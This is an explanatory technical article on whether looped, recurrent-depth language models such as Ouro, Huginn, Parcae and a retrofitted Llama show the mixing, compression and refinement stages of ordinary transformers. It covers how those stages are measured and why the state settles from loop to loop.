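# Stages of inference in language models with recurrent depth, and whether architecture or training produces them

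## What are stages of inference, and what is recurrent depth?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It passes the input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and in an ordinary model each layer runs once, in a fixed order. Neighbouring layers tend to do similar work, and the kind of work changes with depth. Early layers gather context, middle layers build a representation of what the text is about, and late layers determine the next token. A stage of inference is a series of consecutive layers that does one recognisable kind of work.

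A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, runs some of its layers several times before it makes a prediction. Because the same layer then works at several depths, it is not obvious what happens to the stages of inference, which occur at particular depths in ordinary models.

### Inside one layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running state that every layer reads and adds to. A layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, usually makes two additions in turn. Attention lets each token take in information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions (the attention weights) that sum to one. A layer has several attention heads working side by side, each with its own weights. Then a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works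 on each token's vector separately. Write $X$ for the vectors of all the tokens and $n$ for a normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. A common form of the layer is then

$$\hat{X} = X + \mathrm{Attn}(n(X)), \qquad X' = \hat{X} + \mathrm{MLP}(n(\hat{X})).$$

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

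*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) gives an example of this division of labour. The word "unhappiness" may reach a model as three tokens, "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first layers, attention carries information from "un" and "h" into the vector for "appiness". The MLPs then add a representation of the whole word, which gradually comes to dominate that vector. To test whether the vector represented the whole word, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector of a word's last token from inside Llama 2 7B and placed it in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of multi-token words, it failed to produce the full word with a vector from any layer.

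### Four stages, and the evidence from broken models

The phrase "stages of inference" comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024). They took trained models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed that point unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. They then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's, without any retraining.

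The models still kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, but the damage varied widely with depth. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models but not in GPT-2. Almost any single middle layer could be deleted without much harm, and swapping middle layers did even less harm, which suggests that the order of some middle layers hardly matters.

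An earlier deletion test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse. There is therefore good evidence that the first layer is special and that the model tolerates losing a middle layer, but weaker evidence that the final layers are special. Neither experiment by itself establishes four stages, and Lad and colleagues drew the remaining boundaries from other measurements.

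The stage they call detokenization joins word pieces and neighbouring words into units, as in the "unhappiness" example. Attention in the early layers falls mostly on nearby tokens, and some early heads specialise in gathering the pieces of a single word. In the next stage, feature engineering, the model works out properties that depend on context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. A simple classifier trained on the residual stream distinguishes these senses best in the middle layers. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see what the model would predict from it. In the middle layers these predictions are still very uncertain, so the model has the information but has not yet turned it into a guess.

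That starts to happen around the midpoint, in the stage of prediction ensembling. The logit-lens predictions grow steadily more certain and closer to the final output, and the MLPs contain more and more "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens. In the last few layers, prediction neurons are outnumbered by "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens. This stage, called residual sharpening, removes candidates that are no longer needed.

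Lad and colleagues took ordinary models and ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Repeating layers from the later half made the final predictions more certain, and repeating those at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Evidently, a trained layer can be useful when run twice in a row. But a looped model repeats the whole sequence (5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7), so its early layers receive a state that later layers have already processed, and this test doesn't show how they would handle it.

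The four stages summarize average trends. Their boundaries are approximate, two stages can occupy one layer, and individual tokens may take different routes. The preprint's abstract offered "a framework", but the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), more cautiously offers "a hypothesis".

### Three stages, and a mechanism

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers into stages differently. It finds that the mechanism that ends one stage and starts the next lies in the first token of the text, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own.

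In the mixing stage, roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and tokens exchange information. In some models this stage lasts only one layer. Then an MLP writes a massive activation, a few extremely large values, into the first token's residual stream, and the size of that vector grows a thousandfold or more. Most attention heads now focus on the first token, which becomes an attention sink. Because the sink adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, those heads have almost no effect, and mixing stops. This compression stage lasts until about 85% of the depth. Near the end, the other tokens' vectors grow until their sizes are again comparable to the first token's. Attention shifts to sharp, local patterns, such as heads that attend only to the previous token, and the model refines its prediction.

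The name "compression" comes from the finding that, in the middle layers, almost all of the variation in the table of all the tokens' vectors lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one huge vector is enough to cause this. The measure of how widely the variation is spread across directions can therefore drop sharply whatever the other tokens' vectors contain, so a low value is not by itself evidence that the model has condensed the meaning of the text. Classifiers trained on each layer's state give better evidence that the middle layers hold something distinctive, because they do best at 25 to 75% of the depth.

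Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues based the causal claim about the first token on an intervention in Llama 3 8B, in which they removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to that token. The massive activation did not form, the compression largely disappeared, and the share of heads acting as sinks fell from 85–100% to zero.

The two schemes match only roughly. Detokenization corresponds to mixing, and residual sharpening corresponds to refinement. The long compression stage covers feature engineering and most of prediction ensembling. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also see predictions improve in the second half of compression, but they draw no boundary there because no massive activation appears or fades.

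The schemes seem to conflict on early attention. Lad and colleagues find that it is concentrated on nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that it starts diffuse and, in many models, is most local at the end. The conflict probably comes partly from the groups' different measures. Attention spread evenly over the last sixteen tokens is local by the first measure and fairly diffuse by the second, at least in a short text. Also, once an attention sink forms, it draws weight away from nearby tokens, which would register as a loss of locality even if no head attended more to other distant tokens. This explanation is a guess, and it does not settle what the last layers do.

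*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026), the main study of stages in looped models, uses the three-stage scheme with one change. It calls the middle stage "embedding" and identifies it by how well a classifier can read answers from the state, because the looped models it examined do not compress consistently.

### Looped models

In a looped model, the layers that run repeatedly are called the recurrent block, and each pass through the block is a loop. The weights are the same in every loop, and only the incoming state differs. Many designs also have a prelude, made of layers that run once before the first loop, and a coda, made of layers that run once after the last. A virtual layer is one execution of a layer, so a block of 2 stored layers looped 8 times makes 16 virtual layers. Adding a prelude and a coda of 1 layer each brings the totals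 to 4 stored layers and 18 virtual layers.

Many looped models also use input injection, which feeds the encoded input, typically the prelude's output, into the block again at the start of every loop. A common method concatenates this input with the current state and multiplies the result by a learned matrix to restore the normal width. The state can then start as random noise, since the text enters through the injection. Without injection, the text enters only once, and later loops have only what earlier loops left in the residual stream.

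Most of the measurements cover four model families. Ouro, Huginn-0125 and Parcae were trained with loops from the start. Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary model, Llama 3.2 1B, which its developers rearranged and trained further. The layouts below come from Blayney and colleagues, and the layer counts are calculated from them, using four loops for every model so that the counts are comparable.

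| Model | Prelude, recurrent block, coda | Layers stored | Virtual layers at 4 loops | Input injection | Where it normalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 24 | 96 | No | Inputs and outputs of attention and MLP; residual stream after each loop |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 20 | Yes | Inputs of attention and MLP; residual stream after every addition and after each loop |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 14 | 32 | Yes | Inputs of attention and MLP only |
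| Parcae (largest layout) | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 36 | Yes | Inputs of attention and MLP only |

The last column bears directly on the stages because the mechanism that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe depends on one token's vector becoming enormous and staying so for many layers. Normalising the input to attention or to an MLP lets the residual stream grow, while normalising the residual stream itself resets its size.

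### What could happen to the stages, and why

The possibilities are easy to picture with Ouro, which has 24 layers and no prelude or coda. This example assumes that Ouro runs four loops and that the 20% and 85% boundaries are accurate.

The stages might stretch over all 96 virtual layers, with mixing in about the first 19 and refinement in about the last 14. The fifteenth layer of the block would then mix in the first loop, compress in the second and third, and refine in the fourth. This is possible with shared weights because the layer receives a different state in each loop. Alternatively, the stages might repeat in each loop, with about five layers of mixing, fifteen of compression and four of refinement, and each layer would play the same role every time. Or there might be no recognisable stages at all. Blayney and colleagues report repetition in most of the models they studied and no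 recognisable stages in Huginn. In a model with a prelude and a coda, these could carry out the opening and closing stages while the loops repeat only the middle.

The architecture, the training procedure or the task could produce any of these outcomes. Architecture includes how the layers connect, which of them share weights, whether the model injects its input into each loop, and where it normalises. The training procedure includes how many loops developers run on each example, where they apply the loss (the error that training reduces) and which weights they start from. For instance, a loss on every loop's output pushes each loop to end in a usable prediction, and a model that starts from an ordinary model's weights may keep that model's stages. The task is to take in word pieces and output probabilities for the next token, and that alone may favour assembling words early and sharpening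 predictions late.

Architecture can alter a stage. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer, which follows the mix, compress and refine pattern, with models with gated attention, where a learned gate can reduce attention's output. The gated models show no clear compression and much weaker sinks. A plausible reason is that a gated head can do nothing without a sink. The gated models also learn next-token prediction, so the task alone does not require a sharp compression stage.

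The effect of training is harder to isolate, because training involves both a procedure and a task. In the Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that massive activations, sinks and compression appear together at around step 1,000 of 143,000. The model therefore learns the stages, but we cannot tell from the timing whether it learns them because of particular choices in the procedure or because they help it predict text. Comparing models helps only in part. All of them share the same task, so the task could explain why a looped model resembles an ordinary one, but it could not by itself explain why Huginn differs from Parcae. Those two models differ in layout, normalisation and training, so comparing them does not show which of these is responsible.

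Blayney and colleagues ask whether stages "emerge naturally" or whether the looped training procedure induces them. "Naturally" could mean that the transformer layer produces the stages or that the prediction task does. Finding stages in a looped model whose training does nothing to encourage them would show that special training is unnecessary, but not which of these two explanations is right. Distinguishing them requires a different experiment that changes the architecture while holding the task and training fixed.

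## How is a stage measured in a model that reuses its layers?

In an ordinary model, researchers take one measurement per layer and plot it against depth. In a looped model, they take one per virtual layer. Blayney and colleagues plot the results in two ways. The first plot has a curve for each loop, and the curves lie on top of one another if the stages repeat. The second has a line for each stored layer, showing how its measurement changes from loop to loop, and the line stays flat if the layer does the same work every time. If a single sequence of stages spanned all the loops, the curves would differ and the lines would rise or fall.

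The attention measurements come from 256 grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K test set. The model reads each question together with its reference solution, so the measurements describe how it processes a given text, which may differ from how it works out its own answer. Blayney and colleagues found very similar attention patterns on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations.

### How widely attention spreads

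The attention weights of one head form a table. Row $i$ holds the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to itself and the tokens before it. The entropy of a row is 0 when all the weight falls on one token, and it reaches its maximum, $\log i$, when the weight is spread evenly over all $i$ tokens. The mixing score of Blayney and colleagues divides each row's entropy by that maximum and averages the results over rows 2 to $T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $E_i$ is the entropy of row $i$:

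$$E_i = -\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(\frac{E_2}{\log 2}+\frac{E_3}{\log 3}+\dots+\frac{E_T}{\log T}\right).$$

For example, suppose a layer has one head and the text has three tokens. The second token divides its attention evenly between the first token and itself, so row 2 is (0.5, 0.5). Its entropy is $\log 2$, the maximum for two tokens, so the row scores 1. The third token attends only to the first, so row 3 is (1, 0, 0) and scores 0. The layer's score is the average of these two, 0.5. For a real layer, the published curves average over all heads and texts.

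The score revises one that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues introduced, which averages the entropy of every row and can be divided by $\log T$ to keep it between 0 and 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row always has an entropy of 0 and lowers the average. Every later row except the last has fewer than $T$ tokens available, so its entropy cannot reach $\log T$. On the old score, perfectly even attention therefore gets 0.54 in a three-token text, 0.77 at 64 tokens and 0.86 at 1,000. The old score thus rises with the length of the text even if the head behaves in the same way, while the new score gives perfectly even attention a 1 at every length.

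The score still depends somewhat on length. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over the last 16 tokens scores 0.8 at the 32nd token but 0.4 at the 1,024th, because the maximum grows with the number of tokens. Comparisons between models are therefore reliable only if the models read the same texts.

### Where attention lands

A mixing score near 0 shows that each token attends to very few others, but it does not show which ones. The sink rate checks for one particular case, attention to the first token. For each head, it takes the average weight that the first token receives,

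$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1},$$

and the sink rate is the share of the layer's heads for which $s$ is at least 0.3. In the three-token example, $s$ is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.83.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) set the threshold in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They found no principled way to choose it and settled on 0.3 because it was strict without being very sensitive to text length. They also advise comparing texts of equal length, since the measure tends to fall as texts get longer. In a looped model, a fixed threshold can exaggerate small changes. If many heads drift from 0.29 to 0.31 between loops, the sink rate jumps although attention has barely changed.

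More seriously, the sink rate misses sinks on other tokens. OLMo-2, an ordinary model that also has a looped version, often concentrates attention on punctuation, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies additional sinks in some models that differ fundamentally from the first-token kind. A sink rate of zero can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B counted as first-token sinks on ordinary text, but none did when the text was a single repeated token. All the copies had massive activations, so they shared the attention that the first token would otherwise have received.

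Column-sum concentration avoids this dependence on the first token. It adds up the attention that each token receives and divides by the total, which gives shares $\hat{c}_j$. It then measures how unequal these shares are:

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\hat{c}_j\log\hat{c}_j.$$

$C$ is 1 if one token receives all the attention and 0 if all tokens receive equal amounts. It is 0.59 in the three-token example. The table below, worked out from the definitions, shows how the three attention measures respond to simple patterns in a long text.

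| Where each token attends | Mixing score | Counts as a first-token sink? | Column-sum concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all tokens so far | 1 | No | Near 0 |
| Only to the first token | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Only to one early punctuation mark | Near 0 | No | Near 1 |
| Evenly to four early tokens, including the first | Low | No | High |
| Only to itself | 0 | No | 0 |
| Only to the previous token | 0 | No | Near 0 |

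Column-sum concentration detects the sinks that the sink rate misses, but it barely distinguishes a head that attends only to its own token from one that attends to everything. The mixing score separates those two easily. None of the three measures distinguishes attention to the same token from attention to the previous one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues considered combining the mixing score and column-sum concentration into a single number, but found the result uninformative.

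### How compressed the state is

Residual entropy describes the residual stream itself. Stack the vectors of all the tokens into a table $X$. Its singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the entropy shows how evenly those directions share the total:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

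A low value means that a few directions dominate. As the previous section explained, one enormous vector is enough to cause this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if the first token's squared length is $c$ times the sum of all the other squared lengths, the leading direction holds at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the leading direction holds at least 90.9% of the total, whichever way the other 999 vectors point. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%.

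Residual entropy therefore mostly detects massive activations in the models where they occur, and it may miss a middle stage altogether in a looped model whose normalisation prevents them. Excluding the first token from the calculation would show more clearly what happens to the other tokens.

### What can be read from the state

Blayney and colleagues use two further tests, both based on multiple-choice questions, to check whether the state contains anything useful, which the attention measures and residual entropy do not test. The main results come from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four answer choices, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

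The linear probes measure how easily a simple classifier can extract the correct answer from a given virtual layer. Each answer is joined to its question, and the four resulting texts are passed through the model. At the chosen layer, the vectors of all the tokens in a text are averaged, the average is normalised, and a linear function turns it into a single number. Training adjusts this function, but not the language model, so that the correct answer gets the highest number. The probe is then tested on new questions. A peak in accuracy in the middle layers marks the embedding stage.

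Each virtual layer has its own probe, so the same stored layer gets a new probe in each loop. This fairly tests whether the information is present, but accuracies could be equal even if the model encoded the answer quite differently in the second and third loops. Training a probe on one loop and testing it on another would reveal such a change. The average also includes the first token, and where that token has a massive activation, it may dominate the average and make the probe underestimate the information in the other tokens.

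Probes are more informative when a task has known intermediate steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trains small looped models to follow a chain of up to 15 steps through a permutation, a rule that sends each item to another. Its probes test after every layer which step's result can be read from the state, so they can show how far the model has got. School science questions have no agreed sequence of steps to test for.

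The second test uses the logit lens and is meant to detect refinement. With $h$ for the state at a virtual layer, $n$ for the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ for its output matrix, the tokens' scores, or logits, are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,n(h).$$

The scores become probabilities, and the test adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Blayney and colleagues also record the entropy of the predictions, which measures their certainty but not their accuracy.

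*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens works only if the intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer expects. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the model has not settled on an answer or that the answer is there in another format. This problem may be small in ordinary models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice tests on three models using the tuned lens, which learns a translation into the output format for each layer. They found much the same trend with depth.

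The problem could be worse in a looped model with a coda, because the recurrent block never has to produce a state that the output layer can read directly. Parcae has a learned linear map between the block and the coda, and Blayney and colleagues apply that map before the lens but skip the coda. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues had earlier decoded Huginn's states with both the logit lens and a lens that uses the coda, and that the two gave systematically different results across the layers of the recurrent block. A fall in logit-lens accuracy inside such a block is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a prediction.

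A high score on either test does not show that the model uses what the test finds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens in looped models, and it also applies to probes. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. *Inside the Loop* combines its probes with interventions of this kind.

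### Why neuron counts cannot differ between loops

The prediction and suppression neurons that helped Lad and colleagues identify the later stages are less useful here. Each MLP neuron adds its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, shows how the neuron would shift each token's score. Lad and colleagues call it a prediction neuron if most shifts are small and a few are strongly positive, and a suppression neuron if the few large shifts are negative.

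This calculation doesn't depend on the text or the current state. A stored layer has the same weights in every loop, so it also has the same number of each kind of neuron. A plot of these counts would repeat exactly from loop to loop, even in a looped model with random weights. The counts can still show which stored layers have many neurons that can promote or suppress tokens, but Blayney and colleagues use them only as secondary evidence. A neuron's activity does depend on the state, so a count weighted by activity could differ between loops.

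### Comparing a loop with an ordinary model

Blayney and colleagues test whether a loop resembles an ordinary model by comparing its mixing scores with those of a feedforward control. A loop's profile lists, in order, the scores of the layers in the prelude, that loop's pass through the recurrent block, and the coda. For Ouro, the profile covers only the pass through the block. When the control has a different number of layers, as it often does, they interpolate its scores. A layer halfway through the loop's profile, for example, is compared with a value estimated from the layers nearest the control's halfway point.

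They then calculate Pearson's correlation between the looped profile $a$ and the control profile $b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j-\bar{a})(b_j-\bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j-\bar{b})^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 means that one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the layers, so only their order from least to most mixing matters. Blayney and colleagues calculate the correlation for profiles averaged over all the texts and separately for each text. The results agree closely, so it is unlikely that a few unusual texts drive them, but the method has other weaknesses.

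The prelude and coda run only once, so they contribute the same values to every loop's profile. They supply 8 of the 14 values in Retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 in the largest Parcae model. The correlation can therefore look steady from loop to loop even if the recurrent block changes. The profiles also join layers that did not run in sequence. Blayney and colleagues ran these models for 32 loops and compared the first eight, so the profile of loop 1 ends with a coda that ran after loop 32.

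Retrofitted Llama has a further problem, because its prelude and coda come from its own control, Llama 3.2 1B. Although these layers received more training after the conversion, they can be expected to bear some resemblance to the control's layers whatever the loops do. Suppose, for example, that both models score 0.7 in each of the four prelude layers and 0.6 in each of the four coda layers. In the six layers between, the control alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, while the looped model alternates between 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation over those six layers is −1, but over all fourteen it is 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.89 reported for Retrofitted Llama. The real profiles may well match in the middle too, but the overall correlation can't show that they do. Correlating the recurrent block alone with the matching layers of the control would be a better test, although six values could easily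 correlate by chance.

The choice of control also matters. Parcae's control is a model of the same size and design trained with a single loop, so the main difference is the looping. Ouro and Huginn are compared with Llama 3.2 1B, which differs from both in much more than looping, and any of these differences could cause a low correlation. Ordinary models also differ from one another. Bloom 1.7B, for instance, returns to broad mixing in its last layers, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute to how it represents token positions. The correlation analysis includes no pairs of unrelated ordinary models, so it is hard to tell whether a moderate value such as Ouro's 0.47 is low or typical of such pairs.

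Correlation also ignores the overall level of mixing. A loop that mixed half as much as its control at every depth would still have a correlation of 1 with it. Two profiles that both decline steadily overall will correlate strongly even if the sharp transitions that separate their stages fall in different places. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared massive activations with residual entropy, they correlated the changes from one layer to the next, which gives more weight to sudden shifts. But that method fails when a curve is nearly flat, as they found with Llama 3 8B.

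Two layers can have the same mixing score and do different things. A layer scores 0.5 if half its heads attend evenly and half attend only to the first token, but also if every head scores 0.5. The score is also based only on attention weights, not on the value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes on. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, which helps explain why a sink adds so little. The score also leaves out the MLPs.

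The same rise in mixing could have different causes in different looped models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) groups looped models by whether they receive the prompt again in every loop. If mixing rises at the start of each loop in Parcae, the layers may be processing the newly injected input. Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again, so a similar rise there would need another cause.

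## Why does each loop repeat the pattern of the loop before?

A stored layer computes the same function in every loop, so if it receives the same state twice, it attends to the same tokens and makes the same additions to the residual stream. Once the state at the start of a loop stops changing from one loop to the next, every later loop must therefore repeat the same pattern, whatever that pattern is. This accounts for much of the repetition that Blayney and colleagues report.

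Settling does not explain the shape of the pattern. A block can settle into any sequence of attention patterns, including one with no recognisable stages, as Huginn does. The resemblance between one loop and an ordinary model is therefore a separate finding that needs its own evidence. Explaining the repetition itself requires knowing why the state settles in some looped models and keeps moving in others.

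### From a settled block to settled layers

A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged, though the layers inside the loop can still change it along the way. For example, a block might have two layers that act on a single number, where the first halves the number and the second adds the input, which is 3. Starting from 0, the state at the end of each loop is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it gets ever closer to 6. If the state is 6, the first layer halves it to 3 and the second brings it back to 6, and every later loop does the same.

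Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any block (their Proposition 3.1). Suppose a pass through the block starts and ends in state $X$, and call the state after the first layer $Y$. The remaining layers turn $Y$ into $X$, and the first layer of the next loop turns $X$ back into $Y$, so $Y$ also recurs in every loop. The same argument applies to every later layer. Input injection doesn't change this, because every loop receives the same input. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state follows the same closed path in every loop. When Blayney and colleagues plotted the states of Retrofitted Llama along their main directions of variation, the paths of the later loops lay on top of one another.

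Attention must then settle too, because a head computes its weights from the tokens' normalised vectors with matrices that are the same in every loop. Proposition 3.2 turns this into a bound. Let $X_t$ be the table of normalised vectors that enters a layer's attention in loop $t$, and $P_t$ the table of attention weights that results. With the known constant of ½ for the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), the bound is

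$$\lVert P_t - P_{t-1}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{B\,\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1}\rVert .$$

The double bars denote the size (norm) of a matrix, $B$ is an upper limit on the size of $X_t$, $\kappa$ is the size of the fixed matrix that turns pairs of vectors into attention scores, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. As the change in the state goes to zero, so does the change in attention.

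However, the bound is loose. With 100 tokens of 2,048 coordinates each, normalised so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and size measured by the square root of the sum of squares, $B$ is about 450. In a head with 64 dimensions, $B/\sqrt d$ is then about 57. Two tables of attention weights for 100 tokens can differ by at most about 14, so if $\kappa$ is 1, the bound rules nothing out until the state changes by less than about 0.25 per loop. The proposition shows that attention eventually settles, but whether it already repeats in the first few loops has to be measured. Blayney and colleagues compared the attention weights of every pair of virtual layers over eight loops and found that a layer's attention is most similar to its own attention in other loops, even in Ouro, whose state does not settle.

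### Which models settle

To see which models reach a fixed point, Blayney and colleagues ran the four main models for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's state in each loop was from its state in loop 128. Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance must be zero at loop 128 even in a model that never settles, so the evidence of settling is how early the distance levels off near zero.

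Ouro's steps from one loop to the next also become small. This does not guarantee convergence, because steps can shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit, as with 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. But small steps do keep attention similar between neighbouring loops, which is probably why Ouro repeats its pattern over the first few loops even though it has no fixed point.

In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) separately checked Huginn by examining its keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives, and its values, the content vectors that the mixing score leaves out. Their measure of the change from one loop to the next fell from 0.54 to 0.014 over 32 loops. They replaced Huginn's random starting state with one that is always the same for a given text, so the result strictly applies only to that variant.

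They also found evidence that settled loops are not interchangeable. When they stored the keys and values at low precision, the rounding errors in neighbouring late loops had a correlation of 0.87, but the model's output responded to them along nearly unrelated directions, with an alignment of 0.13. A layer can evidently do the same work in two loops and still affect the output differently, presumably because its contribution in the earlier loop goes through one more loop of processing before the output.

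A state can also stay bounded without reaching a fixed point. Huginn's developers had noticed tokens whose states circle in an "orbit" or drift steadily as a "slider". Blayney and colleagues looked for these in every token of the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt (instructions placed before the question), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle. With a long prompt that gave the model a persona, the figure rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token. Padding of the same length raised the share of tokens only to 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the rise. In Retrofitted Llama, the share rounded to zero with every prompt.

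These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. They counted a token as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in at least 90% of the loops. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees between the two states, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. This hardly matters for the stages. Even on the question with Huginn's widest orbit, the mixing scores stayed much the same between loops, though the share of heads acting as attention sinks varied somewhat.

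*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* measures Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks as the system runs, and a system has one exponent for each independent direction. Nearby states converge if all the exponents are negative and drift apart if any is positive, which is the mark of chaos. By this test, Huginn converges in every direction and Ouro 1.4B is "mildly chaotic", which rules out convergence over the loops measured. This is stronger than the evidence from distances, which cannot easily distinguish chaos from very slow convergence.

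The analysis also attributes the growth and shrinkage to parts of each model, and in both models large opposite effects nearly cancel. These effects are spread over 25 sublayers in Ouro, but in Huginn they lie almost entirely between the matrix that injects the input and the first layer of the recurrent block. Measurements at eight points in Huginn's training indicate that its convergence appears early and persists. Something near the point of injection therefore seems to matter a great deal.

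### How the injection matrix shrinks the old state

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, the paper that introduced the Parcae models, write one loop as

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e + R(x_t, e).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at the start of loop $t$, $e$ is the encoded input, and $R$ is everything the attention and MLP layers add. A learned matrix combines the state with the injected input, which gives the first two terms. $A$ is the half that acts on the state, and $B$ (unrelated to the limit in the attention bound) is the half that acts on the input. After that, the layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever $A$ passes on is still there at the end of the loop.

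Without $R$, the behaviour depends on the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales vectors along its characteristic directions. If the radius is below 1, the influence of the starting state fades and $x_t$ approaches a fixed point. If it is above 1, some differences between starting states grow with every loop. The toy block has $A = \tfrac12$ and $Be = 3$, so it settles. If its first layer left the number unchanged instead of halving it, $A$ would be 1 and the state would grow by 3 in every loop.

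In a model without injection, the residual stream carries the old state forward at full strength, so $A$ is the identity matrix and its radius is exactly 1. Prairie and colleagues point out that the same is true if a model simply adds the input to the state. On this analysis, the matrix that scales down the old state before the input is added helps the state settle, and presenting the input again is not enough by itself.

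Proposition 3.3 of Blayney and colleagues shows that this matrix is likely to shrink the state even before training. Xavier initialisation, a standard recipe for starting weights, draws each weight at random with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. If a token's vector has $D$ coordinates, the injection matrix has $2D$ inputs (half from the state and half from the encoded input) and $D$ outputs. The variance is therefore $2/(3D)$. When $D$ is large, the eigenvalues of a random $D \times D$ matrix fill a disc whose radius is the standard deviation of the weights times $\sqrt D$, so

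$$\rho(A) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{3D}}\cdot\sqrt{D} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.82 .$$

The width of the model cancels out. The radius is below 1 because the recipe scales all the weights down to account for the input's $D$ coordinates as well as the state's. If the matrix took in only the state, the variance would be $1/D$ and the radius would be 1, which is exactly on the boundary.

Training could push the radius back up, but Blayney and colleagues measured values well below 1 in the retrofitted models: 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in the version made from TinyLlama and 0.52 in the one made from OLMo-2. However, these are models that developers chose to release, which would exclude any whose state exploded during training. Prairie and colleagues also looked at failed runs and found that those that diverged had learned a radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. Training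 can therefore undo the safe starting value. To prevent this, Prairie and colleagues built Parcae so that its radius cannot reach 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, whereas a comparable looped model without this constraint did so only at the lowest.

Blayney and colleagues report a radius of 0.24 for Huginn, the lowest of all, but it can't be interpreted in the same way as the others. Huginn repeatedly normalises the residual stream, which rescales what $A$ passes on by amounts that depend on the state, so the loop no longer has the form of the equation. Ouro normalises after each loop, so the analysis doesn't apply to it either.

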